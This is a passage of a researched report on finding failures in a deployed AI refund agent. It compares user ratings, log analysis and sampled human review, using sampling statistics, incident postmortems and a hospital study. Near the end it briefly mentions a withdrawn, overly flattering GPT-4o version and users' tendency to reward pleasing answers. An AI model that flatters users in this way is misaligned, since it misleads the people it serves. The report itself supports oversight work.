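Published response rates range from under 1% to over 40%. Over nine weeks, 372 developers using a coding assistant inside Google rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns (0.6%), in about 2% of conversations (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025, *Reading Between the Lines*). The rheumatology patients studied by Wilhelmi and colleagues rated 42.5% of 6,291 answers. *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease* (Lange, Mardi and colleagues, 2026) reports feedback in 13.1% of 2,035 conversations.

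How people came to each system may explain part of the difference. Many of the rheumatology patients heard about the chatbots from their own doctors or patient organisations, and they knew that their data would support research. The Google developers were in the middle of their work. The refund agent's customers are probably more like the developers, though this report has no first-hand figures for refund agents to confirm it. Microsoft's training module gives completion rates of 42% for a thumbs rating and 8% for a longer form, but these are for a fictional retailer and aren't evidence.

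Ratings of the two medical chatbots were 88.7% positive for Parkinson's disease and 92.9% positive for rheumatology, which doesn't fit the NIST workshop attendee's expectation that only unhappy people answer surveys. The shop therefore can't assume the bias runs in a particular direction. Microsoft also warns that people with moderate views may stay silent.

### What response bias does to the numbers

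Suppose 5% of the refund agent's customers whose tasks failed click thumbs-down, 1% of the others click thumbs-up, and nobody else rates anything. The shop receives 195 negative and 961 positive ratings. Negative ratings make up 16.9% of the total, more than four times the true failure rate of 3.9%. The other 3,705 failures go unreported.

In general, if p is the true failure rate, a is the share of failures that customers report and b is the share of successes that they praise, then:

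share of negative ratings = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

This equals p only when a and b are the same. The share of negative ratings can also change while the agent stays the same:

| Situation | Failures | Negative ratings | Positive ratings | Share negative | Unreported failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary month | 3,900 | 195 | 961 | 16.9% | 3,705 |
| Only the willingness to complain doubles | 3,900 | 390 | 961 | 28.9% | 3,510 |
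| Only the number of failures doubles | 7,800 | 390 | 922 | 29.7% | 7,410 |
| Everyone becomes twice as willing to rate | 3,900 | 390 | 1,922 | 16.9% | 3,510 |

The second and third rows have almost identical ratings. If a news story about the shop's refunds doubled customers' willingness to complain, a manager might conclude that the latest version of the agent was twice as bad. The manager could also mistake a real doubling of failures for a change in customers' mood.

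The last row shows the limits of encouraging more people to respond. SE-ML suggests telling users what their feedback has achieved, for example how many translations their corrections improved. If this made everyone twice as willing to rate, the shop would have 390 failures to investigate instead of 195, which is valuable. But as with the reminder banner, the shop still wouldn't know the failure rate, because it can't learn a and b from the ratings.

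### Failures that users don't report or can't see

Customers don't report some failures because they don't bother or don't know about them. For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to classify 100,000 English WildChat conversations, and it marked 62,557 as failures. The user gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of these failures. The problem was visible in 12%, and the remaining 9% were mixed.

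This 79% includes cases where the user noticed the problem and left. In 63% of all conversations, the user wrote only one message, so they never reacted to the answer. Among longer conversations, the share of invisible failures fell to 50%. A model also assigned the labels. A second model's labels usually matched, but both models could make the same errors.

Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message requests. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and the remaining failures were still mostly invisible. Their invisibility is weak evidence about today's users, because no user saw the new answers and so none could object.

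The Parkinson's chatbot provides clearer examples of errors that users may be unable to recognise. Lange and colleagues had neurologists review 100 randomly chosen conversations that an automated check had rated "good". Four contained critical errors. In one, the chatbot mistook a levodopa/carbidopa preparation for a different drug, selegiline. Neither the automated check nor users' ratings had revealed these errors. With only 100 conversations reviewed, the true share of "good" conversations with critical errors could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6% to 9.8%. User feedback did help in another case, when a user responded negatively to wrong information about a clinical trial.

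The refund agent's customers can likewise notice a missing payment or a refund that is too small, but they may not recognise a refund that the policy forbids. If the agent wrongly refuses a refund, the customer may believe its explanation because they have never read the policy.

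## Which outputs should people review, and how many?

Reviewers who know the refund policy can catch mistakes that customers can't see, but they can't read 100,000 traces a month. According to *MAADBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting anomalies in multi-agent systems, each trace in the TRAIL benchmark took 115 minutes of human work, with 35 minutes for a first annotator and 20 for each of four people who checked the result. Another benchmark took 84.3 hours for 184 traces, or about 27.5 minutes each.

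Those annotators were looking for individual errors in long runs. A clerk who only has to decide whether a refund was right might need five minutes, so 600 reviews would take 50 hours. If the shop can spare that much time each month, it then has to choose which 600 traces the clerks should read.

### Measuring the failure rate or finding failures

If the shop wants to know how often the agent fails, for instance to see whether a new version is better than the last, the sample must represent all 100,000 tasks. A representative sample is inefficient for finding failures that engineers can fix, because about 96 of every 100 randomly chosen traces will be successes.

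In *Signals*, Chen, Hafeez and Paracha (2026) compared three ways of choosing agent runs for review. They used each method to draw 100 stored runs from a benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline and retail customers. The first sample was random, the second contained only conversations with at least ten user messages, and the third was chosen by simple rules that searched for signs such as repeated tool calls, corrections and thanks. Three annotators judged whether each run gave a developer at least one plausible idea for improving the agent, without knowing which method had been used to choose it.

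| Sample | Informative runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 54% | 37% |
| Long conversations | 74% | 70% |
| Rule-based signals | 82% | 52% |

Both targeted samples were significantly more informative than the random one, though the difference between the two targeted samples could be due to chance. Even among successful runs, 67% of those selected using the signals were informative, compared with 41% in the random sample. In some of those runs, the agent completed the task but violated policy.

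However, only the random sample gives a fair estimate of the failure rate. A team that treated the long conversations as typical would report a rate of 70%, almost double the random sample's 37%. The rules also can't find a run that reads fluently but is wrong, and the annotators agreed only moderately on what counted as informative.

The shop must also decide what to count. The 3.9% failure rate gives a wrong refund of 5 the same weight as one of 500. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026), which concerns AI models that read administrative records, measures errors in dollars instead. It also separates estimating a total from deciding which machine labels to accept without a human check. If the shop mainly wants to know how much money it loses, it should review large refunds more often than small ones.

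### Five ways to choose traces

| Method | What the shop would do | Main use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | Give every task the same chance of review | Estimating the failure rate | It finds few failures |
| Stratified | Divide tasks into groups and draw a set number at random from each | Estimating the rate more precisely, or for a small group | The shop has to weight the results |
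| Risk-based | Review the tasks most likely to have failed | Finding many failures | It favours failures that the risk score already recognises |
| Uncertainty-based | Review the tasks on which the judge is least sure | Improving the judge | It skips mistakes the judge makes with confidence |
| Complaint-triggered | Review the tasks that customers report | Finding problems that bother customers | It misses failures that customers don't notice or report |

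For stratified sampling, the shop can group tasks by anything it knows about all of them beforehand, such as the size of the refund or the judge's verdict. If 2% of tasks involve Christmas returns, a simple random sample of 600 will contain only about 12. If the shop puts Christmas returns in a separate group, it can review 100 of them.

Risk-based and uncertainty-based sampling can select very different tasks. A task the judge rates as 95% likely to be a failure is high-risk but fairly certain, while one rated at 50% is as uncertain as possible. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) examines when it is worth using a cheap rater's ratings to choose which items an expensive rater, such as a person, should rate. The benefit depends on how large the cheap rater's errors are, how much they differ from item to item, and how much the expensive ratings vary. If the judge were equally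 unreliable on every refund, its uncertainty wouldn't help the shop choose which ones to review.

Complaints are useful leads but, like the thumbs-down ratings and spontaneous drug reports described earlier, a poor basis for a rate.

In *Q: How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?*, part of their FAQ on AI evaluation, Husain and Shankar (2025) suggest starting with exploratory methods, such as random sampling or picking examples from clusters of similar traces, and relying more on targeted signals as the team learns what to look for. They recommend keeping some random traces in every batch, since these may reveal failures that none of the signals detect.

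### A worked example with two groups

Suppose an automated judge flags 10,000 of the month's 100,000 tasks as likely failures. Clerks review 300 randomly chosen flagged tasks and find 90 failures (30%). They also review 300 randomly chosen unflagged tasks and find 3 failures (1%).

Pooling the two samples gives 93 failures in 600 reviews, or 15.5%. This is about four times the true rate, because flagged tasks make up half of the reviews but only a tenth of all tasks. The shop should instead weight each group by its size:

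0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 1% = 3.9%

Another way to see this is to count how many tasks each review represents. The clerks read one in every 33 flagged tasks, so the 90 failures they found there represent about 3,000. They read one in every 300 unflagged tasks, so the 3 failures there represent 900, for a total of about 3,900.

The standard error measures how far such an estimate typically falls from the true rate because of the luck of the draw. For a stratified sample, it is:

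SE = √( Σ W² p(1 − p) / n )

Here W is a group's share of all tasks, p is its failure rate, n is the number of reviews in it, and Σ means adding up the groups. For the two groups:

SE = √( 0.1² × 0.3 × 0.7 / 300 + 0.9² × 0.01 × 0.99 / 300 ) ≈ 0.58 percentage points

A simple random sample of 600 would have a standard error of √(0.039 × 0.961 / 600), or about 0.79 points. The 95% confidence interval, which extends about two standard errors either way, would run from 2.4% to 5.4% for the random sample and from 2.8% to 5.0% for the stratified one. The shop would need about 1,110 random reviews to match the precision of the 600 stratified reviews. These figures hold only if the clerks' verdicts are correct.

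About four-fifths of the remaining variance comes from the unflagged group, where the estimate is based on only 3 failures. One more or one fewer would change the overall estimate by 0.3 points. If the true rate in this group is 1%, there is a 5% chance that the clerks will find no failures there. The overall estimate would then fall to 3.0%, and the formula would give a standard error of only 0.26 points, so the result would look more certain even though it was too low.

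*Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019) describes this problem at YouTube, where reviewers estimate how many videos break the rules. The usual confidence intervals were unreliable when some groups contained few violations. A "stratified Wilson" interval worked better. It effectively adds a few imaginary cases to each group, so a group with no observed violations still contributes some uncertainty.

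Unfinished reviews can bias the estimate too. If failures take longer to confirm than successes, a report based on the reviews completed so far will understate the failure rate. Liu advises waiting until few verdicts are missing.

### How to divide the reviews

The equal split of 300 and 300 is only one option. The table compares five ways of using 600 reviews, assuming the failure rates above:

| Design | Flagged tasks reviewed | Unflagged tasks reviewed | Failures found, on average | Standard error |
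|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | About 60 | About 540 | 23 | 0.79 points |
| Stratified, in proportion to group size | 60 | 540 | 23 | 0.71 points |
| Stratified, equal | 300 | 300 | 93 | 0.58 points |
| Stratified, most precise | 203 | 397 | 65 | 0.55 points |
| Flagged tasks only | 600 | 0 | 180 | No estimate of the overall rate |

Reviewing only flagged tasks finds the most failures, but it leaves 90,000 tasks unexamined. The equal split is a reasonable compromise here because it is almost as precise as the best design and finds more failures. However, the judge had already flagged 90 of the 93 failures found this way, and a team looking for unfamiliar problems might learn more from the other three.

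The most precise design, Neyman allocation, makes the number of reviews in each group proportional to W√(p(1 − p)), where W is the group's share of tasks and p is its failure rate. Larger groups and groups whose outcomes vary more therefore get more reviews. But the shop doesn't know the failure rates until the clerks have reviewed some tasks.

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested whether a judge's scores can substitute for this knowledge. They hid the labels in human-labeled datasets and revealed only those for the outputs each sampling method selected. Grouping outputs by score and sampling from each group in proportion to its size worked well. On three datasets of human preferences, sampling without these groups made the average squared error 7–62% larger.

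Using the scores to give some groups extra reviews was riskier. Across 19 question-answering systems, it reduced the squared error for 13, by as much as 49.5%, but increased it by 71.7% for one. For that system, the judge gave nearly perfect scores to a group of answers, although people accepted only 77% of them. Because the scores suggested that reviewing more of these answers would reveal little, the method gave the group 5 of the 250 reviews instead of 25. When the researchers artificially made the judges' scores more confident, the error grew in 26 of 27 tests.

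A team can also review a first batch and use the results to decide how to divide the rest. For the question-answering systems, this often improved the estimates. But the first batch influences both the sampling and the final result, and intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 88–94% of the time. Liu, Zou and colleagues recommend starting with proportional sampling and adding complications only if evidence shows they help. The shop could begin with 60 flagged and 540 unflagged tasks, then use the failure rates it finds to divide the next month's reviews between the two groups.

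The number of groups should also be small. In one dataset, dividing each of four task categories into ten score levels produced 40 groups. With only 100 labels to share, 30 of the groups received just two each. Using five score levels instead gave a smaller error.

### How many reviews can a judge save?

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes that a judge rate every output and people rate a random part of them. The final estimate combines the judge's average with a correction based on the outputs that people also rated, so it remains valid even if the judge is biased. As the number of judge ratings grows, the human ratings needed fall towards:

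n = n\*(1 − R²)

Here n\* is the number of human ratings needed without a judge, and R² is the squared correlation between the judge's ratings and the human ratings. In Kim's example, n\* is 200 and R² is 0.7. With 2,000 judge ratings, 65 human ratings are enough. Even with unlimited judge ratings, people would still need to provide 60.

The refund judge would save far fewer reviews. It flags 3,000 of the 3,900 failures but also 7,000 successes, so its R² is only about 0.2. The shop would still need about 480 reviews to match 600 simple random ones.

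Kim also calculates the savings from reviewing more outputs in areas where the judge is less reliable. They reach 12.9% when the judge is very good in one area and very poor in another (R² of 0.8 and 0.1), but barely exceed 2% when the gap is smaller (0.6 and 0.3). The refund example suggests larger savings, since proportional sampling would need about 980 reviews to match the precision of 600 under the most precise design. This is because refund outcomes vary far more among flagged tasks than unflagged ones, whereas Kim's formula assumes that human ratings vary equally in both groups.

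### Very rare failures

Some failures are serious but so rare that a monthly sample will probably contain none. Suppose the clerks review n random tasks and never see the agent pay a refund into a stranger's account. If the true rate of this failure is p, the chance of n clean reviews is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the "rule of three":

95% upper limit ≈ 3/n

If 600 reviews find no problems, the problem rate could still be as high as 0.5%, or 500 tasks a month. If 300 reviews of unflagged tasks find no problems, the rate among them could still be as high as 1%, or 900 tasks a month.

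By the same calculation, a random sample of 600 has only a 6% chance of including a failure that affects 1 task in 10,000, even though that failure happens about ten times a month. For a 95% chance, the clerks would have to review about 30,000 tasks, which would take 2,500 hours even at five minutes each.

The rule applies only if reviewers can recognise the failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing medical harms, advises readers who see a claim of "no serious adverse effects" to ask how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked. Clerks who read only the agent's messages could review 30,000 tasks without noticing a payment to the wrong account.

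Measuring how often a rare failure occurs takes even more reviews than finding one. According to Liu's post on YouTube, an estimate within 20% of the true rate requires roughly 100 failures. Reviewers would need about 2,600 random reviews to estimate the refund agent's overall failure rate that closely. They would need a million for a 1-in-10,000 failure, which is ten times the agent's monthly workload.

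YouTube therefore uses importance sampling, which selects risky items more often and then gives each one less weight in the estimate. The ideal chance of selection is proportional to the square root of the estimated risk. A refund task with a 30% risk should be about 5.5 times as likely to be selected as a task with a 1% risk, rather than 30 times. Because risk estimates can become outdated, Liu suggests mixing in a 10% to 50% share of ordinary random selection.

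Pinterest has used a similar system every day for over a year. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) explains that an item's chance of selection depends on how many people saw it and on a risk score. A small constant added to the score keeps every item's chance above zero, which is essential because no weighting can make up for items that the system can never select. If the risk score gets worse, the estimated violation rate generally becomes less precise but not biased. A language model labels the selected items, and people check its accuracy. The measured violation rate correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports.

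A team can also use importance sampling when it generates new outputs to test a model. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), 1,000 samples chosen this way gave estimates of harmful output close to those from 10,000 ordinary samples for most of the requests tested. *Active Measurement* also uses each batch of human labels to improve the model that chooses the next batch, while keeping the overall estimate unbiased.

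None of these methods saves much effort if the risk score is unrelated to the failure. The shop then needs a better clue, such as one payment to a stranger's account. With that, an engineer can search all 100,000 traces for refunds to accounts that don't match the original purchase.

### What teams with deployed agents do

The best-known survey of practice is small on this question. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, received 306 survey responses and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Of the surveyed systems, 86 were in production or a pilot phase, and 31 respondents from that group answered the question about evaluation methods. They could select more than one:

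| Method | Share of the 31 respondents |
|---|---|
| Human evaluation | 74% |
| Automated judge (a language model) | 52% |
| Fixed rules | 42% |

In addition, 39% combined an automated judge with human checks. Pan and colleagues recruited respondents through events, online courses and their own professional networks, so the sample wasn't random. Even if it had been, there were so few respondents that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 86%, rather than the reported 74%. The answers are also a year old.

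The paper's abstract states that 74% "depend primarily on human evaluation", but the survey question recorded which methods teams used, not which one they relied on most. "Human evaluation" also covers both experts approving each action before the agent carries it out and users checking their own results. The survey therefore doesn't show how many teams review a planned sample of outputs.

Pan and colleagues report that every interviewed team with an automated judge also used human review. They cite two teams whose judge gives each output a confidence score. These teams send experts the low-confidence outputs and a random percentage of the high-confidence ones.

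The random checks matter because they can catch the judge's confident mistakes, which a review of low-confidence outputs would miss. A random check of this kind revealed the Parkinson's chatbot's critical errors. In the refund example, clerks who reviewed only the 10,000 flagged tasks would find 3,000 failures and miss the other 900, with no way of knowing they existed.

Random checks can also show that a judge has become less reliable. Suppose the shop changes its returns policy, but the judge keeps applying the old one. The failure rate among unflagged tasks rises from 1% to 3%, which raises the monthly total from 3,900 failures to 5,700. The flagged tasks look the same, but in a random sample of 300 unflagged tasks, the clerks would find about nine failures instead of three. If the rate were still 1%, they would find nine or more in fewer than one month out of 200.

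## Which approach finds more failures?

The most detailed public evidence comes from two Anthropic incident reports, which cover six faults in its Claude models and coding agent. In both cases, users complained for weeks about problems that the company's tests had missed. But these faults became known largely because users noticed them, so the reports can't show how often each approach succeeds. A hospital study that applied three methods to the same patients offers a fairer comparison, although hospital care differs from an agent's work.

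### Three infrastructure bugs in August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces a decline in Claude's answers to three overlapping bugs.

On August 5, a routing error began sending 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On August 29, engineers changed how they spread traffic across servers, which unintentionally made the error more common. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so it affected some users far more than others. Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4 and finished rolling it out on its own platforms by September 16.

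On August 25, engineers introduced a setting that corrupted some output from servers using Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens (pieces of text) that made no sense in context, so an answer in English might contain a Thai word. Engineers reversed the change on September 2.

**Dropped tokens.** On August 25 or 26 (the report gives both dates), Anthropic deployed new code for choosing each token. The code exposed a fault in the compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for the chips, and the system sometimes discarded the most probable token. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the fault, but engineers removed it because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. They rolled back the new code for the model Haiku 3.5 on September 4, and for Opus 3 on September 12 after noticing user reports that matched the bug. They could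 not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4, but rolled back the code there as a precaution.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic had trouble distinguishing their reports from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, when complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Its usual checks included benchmarks, spot checks and releases to small groups of users first. The evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Complaints jumped on August 29, but nobody immediately connected the jump to that day's apparently routine traffic change.

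Privacy rules also slowed the investigation because they limit engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users have not reported as feedback. A report therefore both signaled a problem and made the conversation easier for engineers to examine.

### Three product changes in March and April 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a second episode, this time in the software around the model:

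| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | What went wrong | Checks before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default "reasoning effort", a setting for how much the model thinks | March 4 | April 7 | Users found the agent less intelligent | Internal tests found slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits |
| Deletion of old reasoning when a user resumes a session after an hour | March 26 | April 10 | A bug repeated the deletion at every turn, so the agent forgot why it had made earlier choices | Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by staff |
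| A prompt instruction to keep messages short | April 16 | April 20 | Coding quality fell | Several weeks of internal testing found no decline |

Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but at first neither its tests nor its employees' use of the product reproduced the problems. Each change affected different users at different times, so the combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Two unrelated experiments helped hide the deletion bug, and engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm its cause.

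The deletion bug is the best evidence for user reports, because it passed every check before release. The other two cases are less clear. Tests had already measured a small loss from the lower reasoning effort, but Anthropic underestimated how much users would mind. It had lowered the effort because users complained about long waits, so feedback contributed to the mistake as well as to its correction.

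Engineers found the harmful prompt instruction by removing lines from the prompt and measuring the effect of each with a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Complaints had prompted the investigation, but that evaluation could have caught the problem before release.

Anthropic says that people who used Claude Code's /feedback command, or posted specific, reproducible examples online, ultimately allowed it to find and fix the problems. It was apologising to paying customers at the time, but the history of the deletion bug makes the claim plausible. Tests may also catch more such bugs in future. Opus 4.7 found the bug when Anthropic later gave it the faulty code to review, along with the related code it needed, but Opus 4.6 did not.

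Vague complaints are easier to dismiss than reproducible ones. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, describes complaints spreading alongside speculation that the company was deliberately weakening its models to save computing power. Whether quality had fallen was a separate question from the company's motives. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that some users felt the company's first response had implied nothing was wrong.

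### What logs added

One user's logs recorded a change in behaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) analyses 6,852 stored Claude Code session files. Claude itself produced the analysis, and Nolan reports that it appears to come from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD. The agent read 6.6 files for every one it edited between January 30 and February 12, but only 2.0 between March 8 and March 23. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6% to 34%.

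The logs were much weaker evidence about the cause. The analysis attributed the problem to a reduction in the model's reasoning and linked the decline to a setting that hid reasoning from users. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on Hacker News (as bcherny) that the setting changed only the display. The stored files would therefore lack reasoning that had still taken place, which probably skewed the analysis.

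The count of files read and edited doesn't depend on visible reasoning, so this reply doesn't explain the fall in the ratio. But the ratio had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of February 16, before the first of the three changes that Anthropic later identified. The user had also gone from running 1–3 sessions at once in February to 5–10 or more in early March, across ten projects. Different work could have changed how often the agent needed to read files.

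Engineers learned more when they could combine reports with logs. After users sent the identifiers of five poor sessions, bcherny read the transcripts and checked the company's usage data. Every request had been sent at high effort, which ruled out the lower default as the cause. The turns in which the agent had invented facts contained no reasoning, which suggested a fault in a feature that lets the model decide how much to think. He recommended temporarily turning the feature off. One user reported a huge improvement, but another still got poor results, so the explanation was at best incomplete.

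OpenAI combined the two sources more systematically in October 2025, after users complained about its coding agent, Codex. The team saw no immediate evidence of a problem in its own use or its main product metrics. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes an improved feedback command that let engineers trace a reported conversation to the hardware that processed it. The engineers were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day.

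The team found several small problems, including slightly worse results on some older hardware. A bug that made the model switch languages mid-answer affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Answers also became less accurate when the agent repeatedly summarised a long conversation to save space. But Tibo reports no single large fault that would explain a steady decline. Some users were probably noticing real problems, while others may have been reacting to longer conversations or more complicated setups.

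The investigation also missed a fault that had been present since October 1. Fitch explains in *Ghost in the Codex Machine* that Codex was removing settings that some programs needed to find fast mathematical software. The programs still ran, but slowly, and one test took 2.71 seconds instead of 0.24. Codex removed the settings before its logging started, so the logs did not record this. Fitch reported the cause with a reproducible test on January 8, 2026, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day. This is Fitch's own account, though OpenAI's release notes credit Fitch's investigation. A report is most useful when the user has already done much of an engineer's work, as Fitch had, and few customers of a refund agent could do that.

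### Why small faults are hard to notice

Complaints can look normal for weeks when a bug adds relatively few failures to the total. Suppose a version of the refund agent's misrouting bug sends 0.8% of the month's tasks, or 800, to the wrong server, and 400 of those fail. About 31 of the 800 would have failed without the bug, so it raises the month's failures by about 369, from 3,900 to 4,269.

If customers give a thumbs-down to 5% of failures, as before, the shop receives about 213 negative ratings instead of 195. Chance typically moves a count of this size by about 14 (the square root of 195) from month to month, so an increase of 18 would not stand out. A random review of 600 tasks would do no better, finding about 26 failures instead of 23.

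The shop could find the bug much sooner if each rating were linked to the server that handled the task:

| Server | Tasks | Negative ratings | Share of tasks with a negative rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 99,200 | 193 | 0.19% |
| Wrong | 800 | 20 | 2.5% |

Customers whose tasks went to the wrong server would be about 13 times as likely to complain as other customers. The total number of ratings doesn't show this difference, and a log of server names alone doesn't show which tasks failed. But someone has to think of comparing servers. A team that compares hundreds of such features will find some large differences by chance, so it should check any large difference against a new batch of tasks or a planned review.

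If the bug grew to affect 16% of tasks, the shop would receive about 19 negative ratings a day instead of six or seven. That increase would be enough to alert the shop, but thousands of tasks a month would already be failing.

### How often people or monitors find incidents first

No published study appears to have applied user feedback, log analysis and planned human review to the same set of AI agent tasks. The evaluation of the Parkinson's chatbot used all three, but its neurologists reviewed only conversations that the automated check had already rated "good". The evaluation therefore showed what the other methods missed, but not how many failures each method would find.

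The nearest large comparison concerns cloud services. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, analysed incident records at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024. They compared incidents involving generative AI with those in other services:

| | Generative AI services | Other services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people reported | 38.3% | 13.7% |
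| Incidents that automated monitors found | 61.7% | 86.3% |
| False alarms among people's reports | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| False alarms from monitors | 11.0% | 3.8% |

Monitors found most incidents in both groups, but in the AI services they found a smaller share and raised more false alarms. Chen and colleagues suggest this is partly because teams had adapted existing monitors that did not fully suit the new services. Almost half of the AI services were also still in development or preview. Users often reported the incidents in which the service ran normally but gave poor or inappropriate answers.

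Engineers also resolved incidents faster when monitors detected them, partly because the alerts often came with diagnostic data and a link to a repair guide. Monitors sent 9.3% of their incidents to the wrong team at first, while 14.3% of the AI incidents that people reported had to change teams.

These figures aren't enough to decide how to monitor an agent. "People" includes both engineers and customers, so the 38.3% doesn't measure user feedback alone. Many incidents were outages or failed deployments, which a monitor can detect more easily than a refund that breaks policy. The data end in early 2024 and exclude failures that nobody noticed.

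### A fairer test: three methods, the same hospital patients

Medical researchers have compared reporting, automated screening and expert review more directly. Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, examined the records of 795 adults treated at three large US hospitals in October 2004. They looked for adverse events, meaning unintended injuries from medical care that required further treatment or monitoring, or caused death. They compared:

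- **Voluntary reports** in each hospital's own incident reporting system.
- **Automated indicators**, which search the diagnosis codes that hospitals record at discharge.
- **Structured record review**, in which trained staff, usually nurses and pharmacists, look through a patient's chart for "triggers", such as an antidote or an abnormal laboratory result. They investigate each trigger, and a doctor confirms the findings.

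At one hospital, a local team also examined everything on file about the same patients, including records from before and after the hospital stay. The researchers used this fuller review to estimate each method's sensitivity and specificity, counting patients with at least one event:

| Method | Events found at the three hospitals | Share of all 393 events | Sensitivity at one hospital | Specificity at one hospital |
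|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary reports | 4 | 1.0% | 0% | 100% |
| Automated indicators | 35 | 8.9% | 5.8% | 98.5% |
| Structured record review | 354 | 90.1% | 94.9% | 100% |

Record review found about ten times as many events as the automated indicators and almost 90 times as many as voluntary reports. These differences are too large to attribute to chance. But all the researchers were affiliated with the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, which developed this form of record review and partly funded the study. Even record review relied on written records, so every method would have missed harm that nobody wrote down.

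The methods that found fewer events may still have found some that the others missed. The three counts add up to 393, so the table assigns each event to one method. It is unclear whether the methods never found the same event or the researchers credited shared findings to only one of them. The table lists eight deaths, the most severe category, with four under record review and four under the automated indicators. Eight deaths are too few to compare the methods' ability to find severe harm, but the split is a good reason not to discard a method because its total is low. *Predictive values of trigger tools for identifying adverse events in hospitalized patients* (2025), a review of later research, also notes that one method may miss an event that another identifies.

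### How far the comparison applies to agents

The hospital result suggests that voluntary reports of agent failures can miss nearly everything, even in organisations that encourage reporting, as these hospitals did. It also suggests that the quality of automated screening depends heavily on the data. At the hospital with the fuller review, Classen and colleagues tested a second automated method that used many more diagnosis codes. Its sensitivity was 46.6%, compared with 5.8% for the standard indicators, but its specificity was lower, at 90.1%. An agent's traces are far more detailed than a list of discharge codes, so good log analysis might do better still.

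Other differences could favour any of the three methods. Hospital incident systems mostly collect reports from staff, who may have little time or fear blame. The refund agent's customers have money at stake, so they may be more willing to report a missing payment, though not an overpayment.

The records differ too. Nurses and laboratories record their own independent observations of patients. Much of the text in a refund trace comes from the agent under review, so a clerk who relies on it could repeat the agent's mistakes.

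Hospital reviewers also had many more events to find. About a third of the admissions involved an adverse event, whereas the refund agent fails in only 3.9% of tasks. Reviewers of 795 random refund tasks would find about 31 failures, too few to draw precise conclusions about rare failures, given the sample-size limits described earlier.

The most important difference is coverage. The researchers applied all three methods to the same patients, which was the right way to compare how well each recognises harm. In ordinary use, however, the shop can collect feedback and logs from every task but can afford to review only a few. The number of failures a method finds is therefore:

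failures found = all failures × share of tasks covered × share of covered failures recognised

With the figures from earlier examples, and assuming that clerks recognise every failure they read, the results for one month are:

| Method | Tasks covered | Share of covered failures recognised | Failures found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-down ratings | 100,000 | 5% | 195 |
| Judge reading stored traces | 100,000 | 77% | 3,000, mixed with 7,000 successes |
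| Review of 600 random tasks | 600 | 100% | 23 |

Measured this way, ratings find more than eight times as many failures as random review. Random review would find more only if customers reported fewer than 0.6% of failures. In the hospital study, voluntary reports accounted for 1% of events, so a hospital that reviewed 1 in 100 charts would find about as many events through reports as through review.

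The method that finds the most failures isn't necessarily the best. Someone has to separate the judge's 3,000 failures from its 7,000 false alarms, and response bias distorts the ratings. The random review finds only 23 failures, but it gives a fair estimate of the failure rate and can provide the confirmed verdicts needed to calculate the judge's 77%.

### The three channels compared

Feedback capture takes effort both to collect the data and to handle the findings. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) describes a system that sorts findings about agents by severity. Its fixed rules sent 243 findings to people and left 10,210 to automated monitoring, which cut the number analysts had to examine by a factor of about 43. This reduction is worthwhile only if the rules rarely leave a serious failure to automated monitoring, which could be tested by checking a random sample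 of those findings.

The best use of each channel may also change once a failure is known. Wu examined 15 of the personal assistant's incidents and found that the existing automated checks could not have fully caught any of them in advance. The checks added after each incident would at least partly block a repeat in 13 of the 15 cases. The first result partly reflects selection, since Wu studied only failures that had escaped the automated indicators. Still, the pattern fits the Claude Code episode, in which people noticed a new problem and engineers then built tests to prevent its return. Wu now spends 30 minutes a week reading the assistant's output as a user would, without coding.

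The table summarises each channel's strengths and weaknesses for the refund agent. Its entry on bias includes users' tendency to reward pleasing behaviour, a problem that became prominent when OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025.

| | User feedback | Logs | Planned human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coverage** | Any task, but only if the customer responds | Every task with a stored trace | Only the sampled tasks, such as 600 of 100,000 |
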